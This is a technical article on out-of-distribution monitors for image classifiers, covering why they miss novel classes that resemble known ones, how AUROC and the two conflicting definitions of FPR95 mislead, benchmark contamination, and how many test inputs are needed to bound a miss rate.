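Henzinger and colleagues state that their monitor relies on the values near the network's output being similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. The distance scores depend on much the same assumption. But training enforces the difference only between the known classes, because the training data contains no others.

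A monitor can miss a new class when the classifier has not learned the features that distinguish it from the known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell apart photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost completely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The network could presumably separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur or legs, so training did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. Neither a better threshold nor a better measure of distance would help here, because the difference between cats and dogs is largely missing from the features.

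Classifiers tend to give confident wrong answers for novel classes that closely resemble known ones, which *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". This is a risk for sign 277.1, which looks like the general overtaking ban.

Monitors can miss even objects unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues trained another small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence about real trucks. Larger networks make similar mistakes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues found that every logit-based score they tried indicated as much confidence for pictures of striped surfaces as for known objects.

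Dietterich and Guyer (2022) explain both cases in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* by arguing that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A dog shown to the car-and-truck network may have many unfamiliar features, but if it also activates the features that indicate a truck, the monitor detects no missing features.

*COSTARR* (2025) traces part of the problem to the weights of the output layer. A feature with a weight near zero for the predicted class adds almost nothing to that class's logit, however strong the feature is. Suppose a network has a feature that responds to bicycles but gives it no weight in the class "overtaking ban". If a novel sign has a bicycle as well as all the usual features of the ban, the bicycle leaves that logit nearly unchanged. A monitor that reads the features directly could still detect the bicycle, if the network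 has a feature that responds to it.

Misses of this kind are systematic. If the network's features cannot separate dogs from cats, the monitor will probably miss most dogs, and it will miss the same dog in one video frame after another. Checking the same object again therefore helps much less than it would if the misses were independent.

### Do these monitors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues base a general objection on these failures. People want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A feature-based monitor measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and a logit-based monitor measures how unsure the network is about which known class to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement answers the original question, and that no adjustment of the score will change this.

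The mismatch also causes false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is reasonably unsure which one to name. Although these photographs come from the training distribution, the network's uncertainty about them resembles its uncertainty about novel ones. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with novel pictures, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6.

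They then tested the softmax rule on 14 modern networks trained or fine-tuned for ImageNet, using three collections of unfamiliar images and accepting 95% of the known ones. The average miss rate was 66.5%, ranging from 45% for the largest network on photographs of plants and animals to 83% for a small one on a collection of classes chosen to be absent from ImageNet. The other logit-based scores, including energy, also had average miss rates above 60%.

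To find out how much of the error lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on features of both known and novel pictures. No real monitor could be trained this way, because it would need examples of the novelty in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. The largest network they tested, trained on an internet-scale set of images, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on the hardest collection.

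"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might do better with the same features. The oracle also used only the last hidden layer, while Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separate known from unfamiliar pictures better. But a real monitor is at a much greater disadvantage than the oracle, so these limitations do little to strengthen the case for the methods in use.

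A second experiment seems more damaging. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis monitor only the directions in feature space that best separated known from novel pictures, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. So the useful information was often there, but the ordinary distance obscured it by including irrelevant differences. The best directions for one kind of novelty made the monitor worse at detecting others, and someone who builds a monitor from known pictures alone cannot tell which directions will matter.

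Li and colleagues also go through the usual remedies and find each of them wanting:

- **Combining features and logits** helps with some networks and image collections but not consistently.
- **Using several networks**, or other estimates of how unsure a network is about its own parameters, becomes less useful as training data grows. With enough data the uncertainty disappears, but novel inputs do not.
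- **Adding a class for "anything else"** works if the examples in it resemble the novelty that later turns up. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither known class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers** improved the detection of most novel classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.
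- **Modelling the known pictures directly**, without a classifier, can fail too. One modern image generator, used in this way, was unable to detect textures.

More, and more varied, training data does help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the network then learns features that its own classes do not require. But some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because detection jumped for several networks that had earlier been trained on the collection from which the "novel" test pictures came. Those pictures were new only in the sense that they belonged to none of the classes on the network's list.

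The objection is convincing against the claim that an ordinary classifier's score shows whether an input is novel, but less convincing as a reason to leave the monitor out. With a miss rate of 66.5%, the monitor caught about a third of the unfamiliar pictures while rejecting 5% of the known ones. Without it, the system would have accepted every unfamiliar picture. Rejecting pictures at random at the same rate would have caught 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues themselves note that the plain softmax rule remains competitive with newer methods, so this modest benefit requires almost no extra computation.

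The main practical argument for adding monitors after training is cost. Pasarkar and Dieng observe that these monitors have often become the cheapest and most practical option as networks and their training sets have grown. They see the monitor's role as sending suspicious inputs to human review or another fallback, which does not require it to catch everything. Schotschneider and colleagues likewise recommend monitors as a complement to testing before release, not a replacement. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk and favour combining several, though the results of Li and colleagues suggest that combining them will help less than expected when they all use the same features.

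How often a monitor misses novel inputs also depends on what those inputs are. If a digit reader occasionally receives a blank page or a photograph, its monitor may catch nearly all of them. Evidence suggests that monitors are less reliable when a new input resembles a familiar one, so the designers of a car that has to notice new signs similar to old ones should assume that its monitor will often miss them.

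## How is the miss rate measured and reported?

Researchers measure a miss rate by giving the monitor test inputs that they have already sorted into known and OOD, and counting how many of the OOD inputs it accepts. Papers summarise these counts under half a dozen names. One of the most common, FPR95, has two definitions, which can give values that differ by a factor of two for the same monitor.

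Suppose a monitor scores inputs by familiarity, which is a novelty score with the sign reversed, so low scores raise alarms. Scores for known inputs are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Scores for OOD inputs are also normally distributed, but with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. OOD inputs therefore tend to score lower, but their scores vary more, and some are as high as the highest scores of known inputs.

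### Error rates at one threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.355, which lets 95% of known inputs through. In a test with 1,000 inputs of each kind, one would expect roughly these counts:

| | Alarm | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 OOD inputs** | 570 correct alarms (TP) | 430 misses (FN) |
| **1,000 known inputs** | 50 false alarms (FP) | 950 correct acceptances (TN) |

Four rates follow from them:

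| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 57% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall | 43% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 92% |

The miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. The miss rate is also an average over the out-of-distribution inputs in the test, so a rate of 43% could mean that the monitor misses every input from some new classes and catches every input from the others.

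With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor checking a camera that takes 30 pictures a second raises about 90 false alarms a minute. If the testers sort inputs by distribution, the rate also includes useful alarms on familiar signs that the classifier misread.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common OOD inputs are. The 92% precision comes from a test with equal numbers of known and OOD inputs, the ratio that *ProtoGCD* (2025) also uses. If only one input in 1,000 is OOD, 100,000 inputs include 100 OOD ones. The same monitor at the same threshold catches 57 of these, misses 43 and raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 1%.

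In object detection, some misses are not counted, because the monitor scores only the boxes that the detector draws and an unknown object may have no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 cannot account for such objects, and questions whether the two measures are sufficient for safety-critical use.

### AUROC and AUPR

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it, which *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) writes as an integral. In the terms used here:

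AUROC = ∫ recall d(false-alarm rate), from 0 to 1

The previous section described AUROC as a probability, which makes it easy to compute here. The difference between a random known score and a random OOD score has mean 2 and variance 1² + 2² = 5, so the known input looks more familiar with probability Φ(2/√5), or about 0.81. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.)

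The integral also shows why AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use. AUROC is the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, equally weighted. Half of that weight falls on thresholds at which the monitor rejects more than half of all known inputs, and hardly anyone would use such a threshold. A monitor in operation has one threshold, and its recall there can be far from the average.

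Exchanging the two standard deviations of the first monitor, A, gives a second monitor, B, whose known scores have a standard deviation of 2 and whose OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1. B's AUROC is still 0.81 because the variances still add up to 5.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 43% | 90% |
| 10% | 36% | 71% |
| 50% | 16% | 2% |

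B is nearly useless at any false-alarm rate that would be acceptable in a car or a hospital. Its AUROC comes from settings where it rejects at least half of the known inputs.

Real monitors show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), compares methods built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. With ImageNet classes as the known ones and photographs of places as the unfamiliar ones, AdaNeg has a higher AUROC than CSP (94.6% against 92.9%). But when both accept 95% of known pictures, AdaNeg misses 34% of the unfamiliar pictures and CSP only 29%, so choosing by AUROC would mean picking the monitor with more misses.

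A monitor can also get a high AUROC by responding to something other than novelty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested monitors on a simulated moon lander by introducing a fault a third of the way through each flight. One monitor had a high AUROC because its scores differed between the early and late parts of a flight even without a fault. When the researchers compared faulty and fault-free flights at the same moments, its average AUROC fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

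AUROC is popular because nobody has to choose a threshold, and its value does not depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test or on which group counts as positive. However, *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. For example, because AUROC does not depend on their share, Monitor A's AUROC remains 0.81 when one input in 1,000 is OOD and 99% of the monitor's alarms are false.

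The usual remedy is AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall:

AUPR = ∫ precision d(recall), from 0 to 1

Like AUROC, AUPR averages over all thresholds. It reflects how rare positive inputs are, but only in the test set. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of test inputs that are positive, so a high value may mean only that most test inputs were positive.

The software library pytorch-ood publishes benchmark results for the softmax rule on ImageNet-O. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) explains that the makers of this collection selected pictures that a classifier named with high confidence. The AUROC is 29%, much worse than guessing. The library also reports an AUPR of 2.5% with the novel pictures as positives and 94.9% with the known pictures as positives. ImageNet-O has 2,000 pictures and the usual ImageNet test set has 50,000, so about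 96% of the pictures are known. Guessing would therefore score about 96% with known pictures as positives, slightly better than the softmax rule's 94.9%.

### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike an area under a curve, it describes a single threshold. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs count as positives.

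When **known inputs are the positives**, a true positive is a known input that the monitor accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. FPR95 is the miss rate when the monitor accepts 95% of known inputs. The miss rates in the previous section use this setting.

When OOD inputs are treated as the positives, a true positive is an OOD input that sets off an alarm, and a false positive is a known input that sets one off. FPR95 is then the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs.

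For monitor A, the first convention puts the threshold at 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. An OOD input scores above this with probability 1 − Φ(0.355/2), so the FPR95 is about 43%. Under the second convention, the threshold has to exceed 95% of OOD scores, so it is 2 × 1.645 = 3.29. A known input scores below this with probability Φ(3.29 − 2), so the FPR95 is about 90%.

Some papers use other names for the same settings, which adds to the confusion:

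| Name | Positives | Value for A | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | Known inputs | 43% | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
| TNR at 95% TPR | Known inputs | 57% | Recall at 5% false alarms |
| TPR at 5% FPR | OOD inputs | 57% | Recall at 5% false alarms |
| FPR95 | OOD inputs | 90% | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |

The first three rows carry the same information, and the fourth describes a different threshold. No formula converts an FPR95 from one convention to the other, because the result depends on the shapes of both score distributions. Monitor B has the reverse of Monitor A's values, with 90% under the first convention and 43% under the second. If one paper reported A under the first convention and another reported B under the second, both would report 43%, and a reader would think the monitors were equally good.

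Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced the two conventions through the literature. They found that papers citing one another switch between them without saying so. They then computed both values for the same monitors, with CIFAR-10 as the known pictures and the results averaged over six unfamiliar collections:

| Network | Miss rate, 95% of known accepted | False-alarm rate, 95% of OOD caught |
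|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.7% | 30.8% |
| Training with artificial outliers (VOS) | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Their best combination | 11.9% | 12.0% |

Training with artificial outliers more than halves the error in the first column but makes only a small difference to the second. The abstract of the same paper nevertheless reports a 77% improvement in "FPR95" without saying which kind. The figure matches the drop in the miss rate from 51.7% to 11.9%, whereas the false-alarm rate fell by 61%.

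Despite the warning, papers still define the measure in opposite ways. In May 2026, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, defined it as the probability that an OOD input is mistaken for a known one. In the same month, *What Information Matters?* defined it as the rate at which known inputs are mistaken for OOD, which is a false-alarm rate. In July, Mittag and colleagues counted anomalies as the positives, which also makes the measure a false-alarm rate.

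Definitions differ even among papers on one kind of data, graphs (items and the links between them). *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the false-alarm definition, and *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses the miss-rate definition. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) describes samples only as "positive" and "negative" in its definition, so it fits both.

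A written definition may not settle which number a paper reports, either. *What Information Matters?* and *Text Meets Topology* both say they follow earlier practice and cite the energy-score paper of Liu and colleagues, which counts known inputs as the positives. So *What Information Matters?* may have computed miss rates and described them wrongly, but only the code could show this.

The survey by Lu and colleagues gives two conflicting accounts of FPR95 in one paragraph. It defines FPR95 as the proportion of OOD inputs that the monitor classifies as known, but then describes it as showing the model's "propensity for false alarms". Under the definition, a false positive is an OOD input that raises no alarm. The survey lists an average FPR95 of 25.4% for the NegLabel method. By the definition, NegLabel misses about a quarter of unfamiliar pictures, which is a safety problem, and raises false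 alarms on 5% of known ones. A reader who relied on the description would instead expect false alarms on about a quarter of known pictures and might reject the monitor as a nuisance.

The miss-rate version is more practical because engineers can set its threshold with known inputs alone. The other version needs a representative sample of OOD inputs, which they rarely have before the system is in use. However, it measures something that matters for safety: the share of known inputs a monitor would wrongly flag if it were set to catch nearly all OOD inputs. For monitor A that share is 90%, which cannot be inferred from the 43% figure.

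Both versions also depend on the choice of 95%, which *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on monitoring arc welding, calls arbitrary. The choice can matter a lot. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a miss rate of 30.5% on house numbers at the usual setting. They also report a "detection error", the lowest average of miss rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold, of 8.8%, so the two rates add up to 17.6% at the best threshold. The false-alarm rate there must be above 5%, since the miss rate would otherwise be at least 30.5%, and this leaves less than 12.6% for the misses. Accepting somewhat more false alarms would thus have cut the misses by more than half, which can't be worked out from FPR95 alone.

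### What a report has to state

The ambiguity is easy to remove. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the measure as FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for inputs from new classes and ID for inputs from known ones, so the name shows which group each rate refers to. Torch Uncertainty's source code for the metric requires users to specify the positive label. A plain description such as "miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate" is also hard to misread.

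Besides naming the positive class, a report has to give the threshold and explain how it was chosen. With FPR95, the 95% condition determines the threshold, often from the same test scores that are then evaluated. The formula in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, for example, selects the threshold whose true positive rate comes closest to 95%. *What Information Matters?* describes FPR95 as independent of the threshold, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to pick one. An engineer has to set the threshold beforehand with other data, so the monitor may accept 93% or 97% of the known inputs it receives in use. Using the OOD test inputs to choose the threshold is a bigger problem, because the resulting miss rate assumes knowledge that nobody will have in operation.

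Finally, the report has to give both error rates at that threshold and the number of inputs behind each. For monitor A, a sufficient statement would be: "Positive means alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the familiarity score is below 0.355, a value we chose so that 95% of a separate set of known inputs would pass. On the test inputs, it missed 430 of 1,000 OOD inputs and raised false alarms on 50 of 1,000 known ones." A reader can use this to work out the precision for any share of OOD inputs, but couldn't do so from an AUROC of 0.81 or an unlabelled FPR95 of 43%. Measuring the effect on a whole system takes further metrics, such as Guerin and colleagues' Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, which also require a definite threshold.

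## What should a monitor be tested on?

A monitor's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which OOD inputs it was tested on. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 monitors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with each monitor set to accept 95% of pictures from those classes. The lowest miss rate was 1.2% on photographs of unfamiliar plants and 65% on photographs of objects that people had once mistaken for members of those classes.

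Nobody can collect in advance the novel inputs that a system will meet after release, so testers use stand-ins.

### Stand-ins for future novelty

One option is to leave some classes out of training and show them to the monitor later, as Henzinger and colleagues did with digits, clothing and traffic signs. The held-out pictures usually come from the same source as the known ones, so the monitor has to recognise them by their content. Sign 277.1 poses a similar problem, because a car will see it through the same camera as every other sign. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which describes a widely used benchmark for monitors, considers the method well suited to such cases, but warns that dividing one collection leaves fewer known and fewer novel classes, so the test is smaller and simpler than the real problem. The test also requires a specially trained classifier, because the one for release has learned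 all the classes.

Most benchmarks instead treat one whole collection as known and take the novel pictures from others. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) divides these other collections into near-OOD, which differ from the known pictures only in content, and far-OOD, which also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near collections are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones include handwritten digits and house numbers. For an ImageNet classifier, the near collections are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues compiled by hand. The far ones are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O.

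Most collections in the research literature are far, according to *OpenOOD v1.5*, and a monitor can catch far pictures by responding to their changed appearance rather than their new content. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a collection of new classes chosen to avoid unnecessary changes in appearance. Many newer monitors lost their advantage on these pictures because they had been responding more to appearance than to content. Such a monitor could do well on a far benchmark and still miss a new road sign on a clear day.

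The choice of stand-in can even reverse the ranking of two monitors. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. A monitor for such a model can add a list of names for other things and raise an alarm when the picture matches those names too well. They compared a list drawn from a general dictionary with a list of close relatives of each known class, named by a language model. Averaged over eight models, the monitor missed 1.2% of the plants with the dictionary list and 40.4% with the list of relatives. On the objects that people had mistaken for ImageNet classes, it missed 74.6% with the dictionary list and 58.6% with the relatives. With the correct names of those objects on the list, which no engineer would have in advance, the miss rate fell to 13.8%.

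Artificial corruptions are easier to produce. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws 10,000 pictures from the 75 combinations. Testers can increase the damage step by step and always know the true class. But corruptions produce only covariate shift, so they don't test whether a monitor detects novel classes.

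A monitor should also be tested on easy cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic pictures, including plain black, white and grey ones, and suggest that a monitor fails a set if it misses more than 10% of the pictures in it. The Mahalanobis monitor was among the best on natural photographs. But on two versions of ConvNeXt, a common network, it accepted every black, white and grey picture, while the simple softmax rule rejected them all. A covered lens or broken camera could produce such pictures, and a test on photographs alone would not have exposed the weakness.

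### Tuning on the test collection

Stand-ins become less trustworthy when developers also use them to build the monitor. As a precaution, developers usually tune the monitor on half the pictures in an OOD collection and test it on the other half, which shows whether it has memorised individual pictures. But Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that the monitor may instead have learned to recognise that collection. They therefore repeated the tests with monitors tuned only on other collections.

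| Monitor | Known pictures | AUROC, tuned on the test collection | AUROC, tuned on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear score on the features | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| No tuning | ImageNet | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Linear score on the features | ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the tuned monitor seemed far better than the untuned one but was worse on collections it had not seen. For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive the loss as

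loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the shift from the average features of known pictures to those of the test collection, relative to the usual spread of the features. θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the collections used for tuning. If every kind of novelty moved the features in the same direction, θ would be zero and no separation would be lost. For scores that could depend on which known class a picture resembled, the average cosine was 0.42, so more than half of the separation was lost.

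Tuning a single number on a collection set aside for that purpose caused no measurable loss. If the tuning is more flexible than that, a fair test needs novel inputs from a source not used in the tuning.

### Known objects in "novel" pictures

Many supposedly novel test pictures contain known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common test collections for ImageNet and found two causes. Sometimes a whole class in the collection overlaps with a known one, as when a collection of places includes hayfields and ImageNet has the class "hay". Other times a known object happens to be in the picture, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra among pictures of stripes.

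The table combines their counts with the miss rates that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for EVA02-L, first on the full collections and then on the inspected samples after removing the pictures that contained known objects.

| Test collection | Pictures with a known object | Miss rate, full collection | Miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
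| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Over all 11 collections in the comparison, cleaning cut the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. The direction of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share c of the test pictures contains known objects. If the monitor accepts a share a of these pictures and a share m of the truly novel ones, then

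measured miss rate = (1 − c)m + ca = m + c(a − m)

The measured miss rate is too high whenever a is greater than m, as it is for any useful monitor, because such a monitor accepts known objects more readily than novel ones. A perfect monitor would still have a measured miss rate of ca, and might look worse than a poor monitor.

For Places, the formula implies that the monitor accepted only about 36% of the pictures with known objects. This figure is rough because the best monitor on the full collection was not the best on the cleaned one. Many of the known objects are probably small or in the background. The test counts the 64% it rejected as correct alarms, although some may be false alarms, so contamination can also make a monitor look better than it is.

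Contamination also puts better classifiers at a disadvantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, which are. A strong network classified the picture as oranges with high confidence, so its monitor accepted it, which counted as a miss. A weaker network classified it as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its monitor rejected it, which counted as a success.

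Whether the first result is an error depends on the task. Under their definition, a picture is OOD only if it contains no known object. This is fair for a program that may name anything in the picture, but a car that recognised only the oranges would still have missed the animal.

Known collections contain mistakes too. The 655 pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from the ImageNet validation set, where they had wrong labels. For example, a picture of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labelled "electric ray". To find these pictures, Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 that an earlier re-labelling project could not assign to any ImageNet class. At least two annotators judged each picture, using a language model's description and a reverse image search. The researchers kept only the pictures that the annotators agreed belonged to a specific class outside ImageNet.

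An ordinary test treats these 655 pictures as known, so it counts every alarm on them as false. They make up only 1.3% of the 50,000 pictures in the validation set, but a 5% false-alarm rate allows only 2,500 alarms. The best monitor for EVA02-L rejects about 230 of the 655, so nearly a tenth of its "false" alarms would be correct.

### Where miss rates stand

Vishwakarma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that miss rates on OpenOOD ranged from 60 to 96% when monitors accepted 95% of known inputs. In newer ImageNet results at the same setting, the miss rate depends heavily on the network and the kind of novelty. The first two columns of figures are averages over three networks, from Pasarkar and Dieng, who compare the softmax rule with their own score, which measures how much a picture's features would add to the diversity of the known pictures' features. The last two columns come from Rozumnyi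 and colleagues and give the best result of 21 monitors for each collection.

| Novel pictures | Softmax rule | Diversity score | Best of 21, ResNet-50 | Best of 21, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | not tested | not tested | 80% | 65% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 81% | 76% | 73% | 33% |
| NINCO (near) | 65% | 47% | 59% | 17% |
| Textures (far) | 59% | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 52% | 29% | 45% | 6% |
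| iNaturalist plants (far) | 41% | 13% | 31% | 1% |

On the standard benchmark collections, the diversity score missed an average of 62% of near pictures and 24% of far ones. With EVA02-L and the best monitor for each collection, the averages were 25% and 9%. Contamination inflates some of these figures, especially for SSB-hard, but EVA02-L's best monitor still missed 24% of the cleaned SSB-hard sample.

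The "best of 21" columns are optimistic because they report whichever monitor scored best in the test, whereas an engineer would have to pick one in advance. For EVA02-L, seven different monitors won on the 11 standard collections.

EVA02-L had earlier been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the "novel" pictures in SSB-hard. Some of the networks that Li and colleagues tested had also been trained on a source of their "novel" pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such overlap helped another network and found no substantial extra gain on the overlapping classes. Broad training may therefore also help with classes that the network has not seen.

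The 2024 range still holds for some monitors. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested several monitors on the ConvNeXt-B network. The energy score missed 91% of near pictures and 96% of far ones. The rate for far pictures is slightly worse than the 95% that random rejection would miss. GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, missed 59% of near pictures and 47% of far ones. Adding a second signal based on the network's features reduced GEN's miss rates to 53% and 37%.

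Far pictures aren't always much easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known collection, Pasarkar and Dieng's diversity score missed about 55% of near pictures and 52% of far ones. With CIFAR-10, it missed about 35% of near pictures and 23% of far ones.

Averages over a collection also hide large differences between classes. In 2023 tests on NINCO by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best combination of network and monitor missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions. It also missed 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. The fur seals were recognisable, since a similar network that had "fur seal" among its classes identified 92% of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the miss rate for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of novelty that matter to them.

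### How many novel inputs does a test need?

A few hundred pictures are enough to show that a monitor is poor. If n test inputs are independent and the true miss rate is p, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 65% measured on 655 pictures, this is 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 69%. To test the effect of sample size, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 pictures from each of the larger collections. The average miss rate of the subsets stayed within 0.13 points of the full collection's rate.

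Showing that a miss rate is very low takes many more inputs. Suppose a monitor catches all n novel inputs in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. A test with no misses on 300 novel inputs therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 novel inputs if the monitor misses none, or about 4,750 if it misses one.

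Good monitors can easily fail such a test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 inputs. To make a good monitor more likely to pass, testers need a larger sample and a rule that allows a few misses. They should also fix the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the bound invalid.

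#### Why video frames don't count separately

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but these are not 3,000 independent trials, because a monitor tends to miss the same object in frame after frame. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of frames per object and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's verdicts on two frames of the same object. Suppose a car films 30 unfamiliar signs for 100 frames each. If the verdict never changes while a sign is in view, ρ is 1 and the test has only 30 effective trials. Catching all 30 signs gives an upper bound of about 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that someone would get by counting frames. Even with a correlation of 0.5, there are only about 59 effective trials and the bound is 5%.

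The solution is to count separate encounters and film them in different places, weather and light. Thirty encounters with copies of one sign on the same afternoon would still be closely related.

#### Why the bound covers only one kind of novelty

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of those the monitor will receive. If a monitor caught all 3,000 pictures in a random sample of unfamiliar plants, the 0.1% bound would apply only to plants of that sort, and testing more plants would not extend it to doughnuts or fur seals. The gap between 1.2% for plants and 65% for Fi-ImageNet-1k shows how wrong such an extrapolation could be.

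A collection with many classes helps less than its number of pictures suggests. NINCO has 5,879 pictures but only 64 classes, or about 92 pictures per class. A perfect result would give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 0.05% for pictures drawn from the same mixture, but about 3% for an average-sized class on its own. For new classes, the relevant sample size is closer to 64, so a monitor that handled all 64 classes well could still fail on up to 4.6% of other classes, even assuming the 64 were chosen at random.

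Bitterwolf and colleagues did not choose their test concepts at random, and explain that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts that might turn up in use. Vishwakarma and colleagues add that the mix of novel inputs can change after release, so a small sample collected beforehand cannot guarantee the miss rate. A statistical bound is therefore useful for novel inputs that engineers can describe and sample, such as the road signs of a neighbouring country, but it can't cover objects that nobody has thought of.

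### Should the test look for unfamiliar inputs or classifier errors?

All these tests measure whether a monitor can separate novel inputs from known ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to test, because a monitor is meant to stop wrong answers and a classifier can also be wrong about known inputs.

The difference was tested on three known collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), each combined with nine sets of OOD inputs. Three sets had novel classes, three had changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make the network fail. Testing two networks on each combination gave 54 scenarios.

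The researchers knew which inputs were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector that rejected all of them and accepted everything else. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it stopped. Even in the 18 scenarios with novel classes, it stopped a median of less than 93% of the errors. All the errors it missed were on pictures of known classes. The detector did even worse with altered pictures and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

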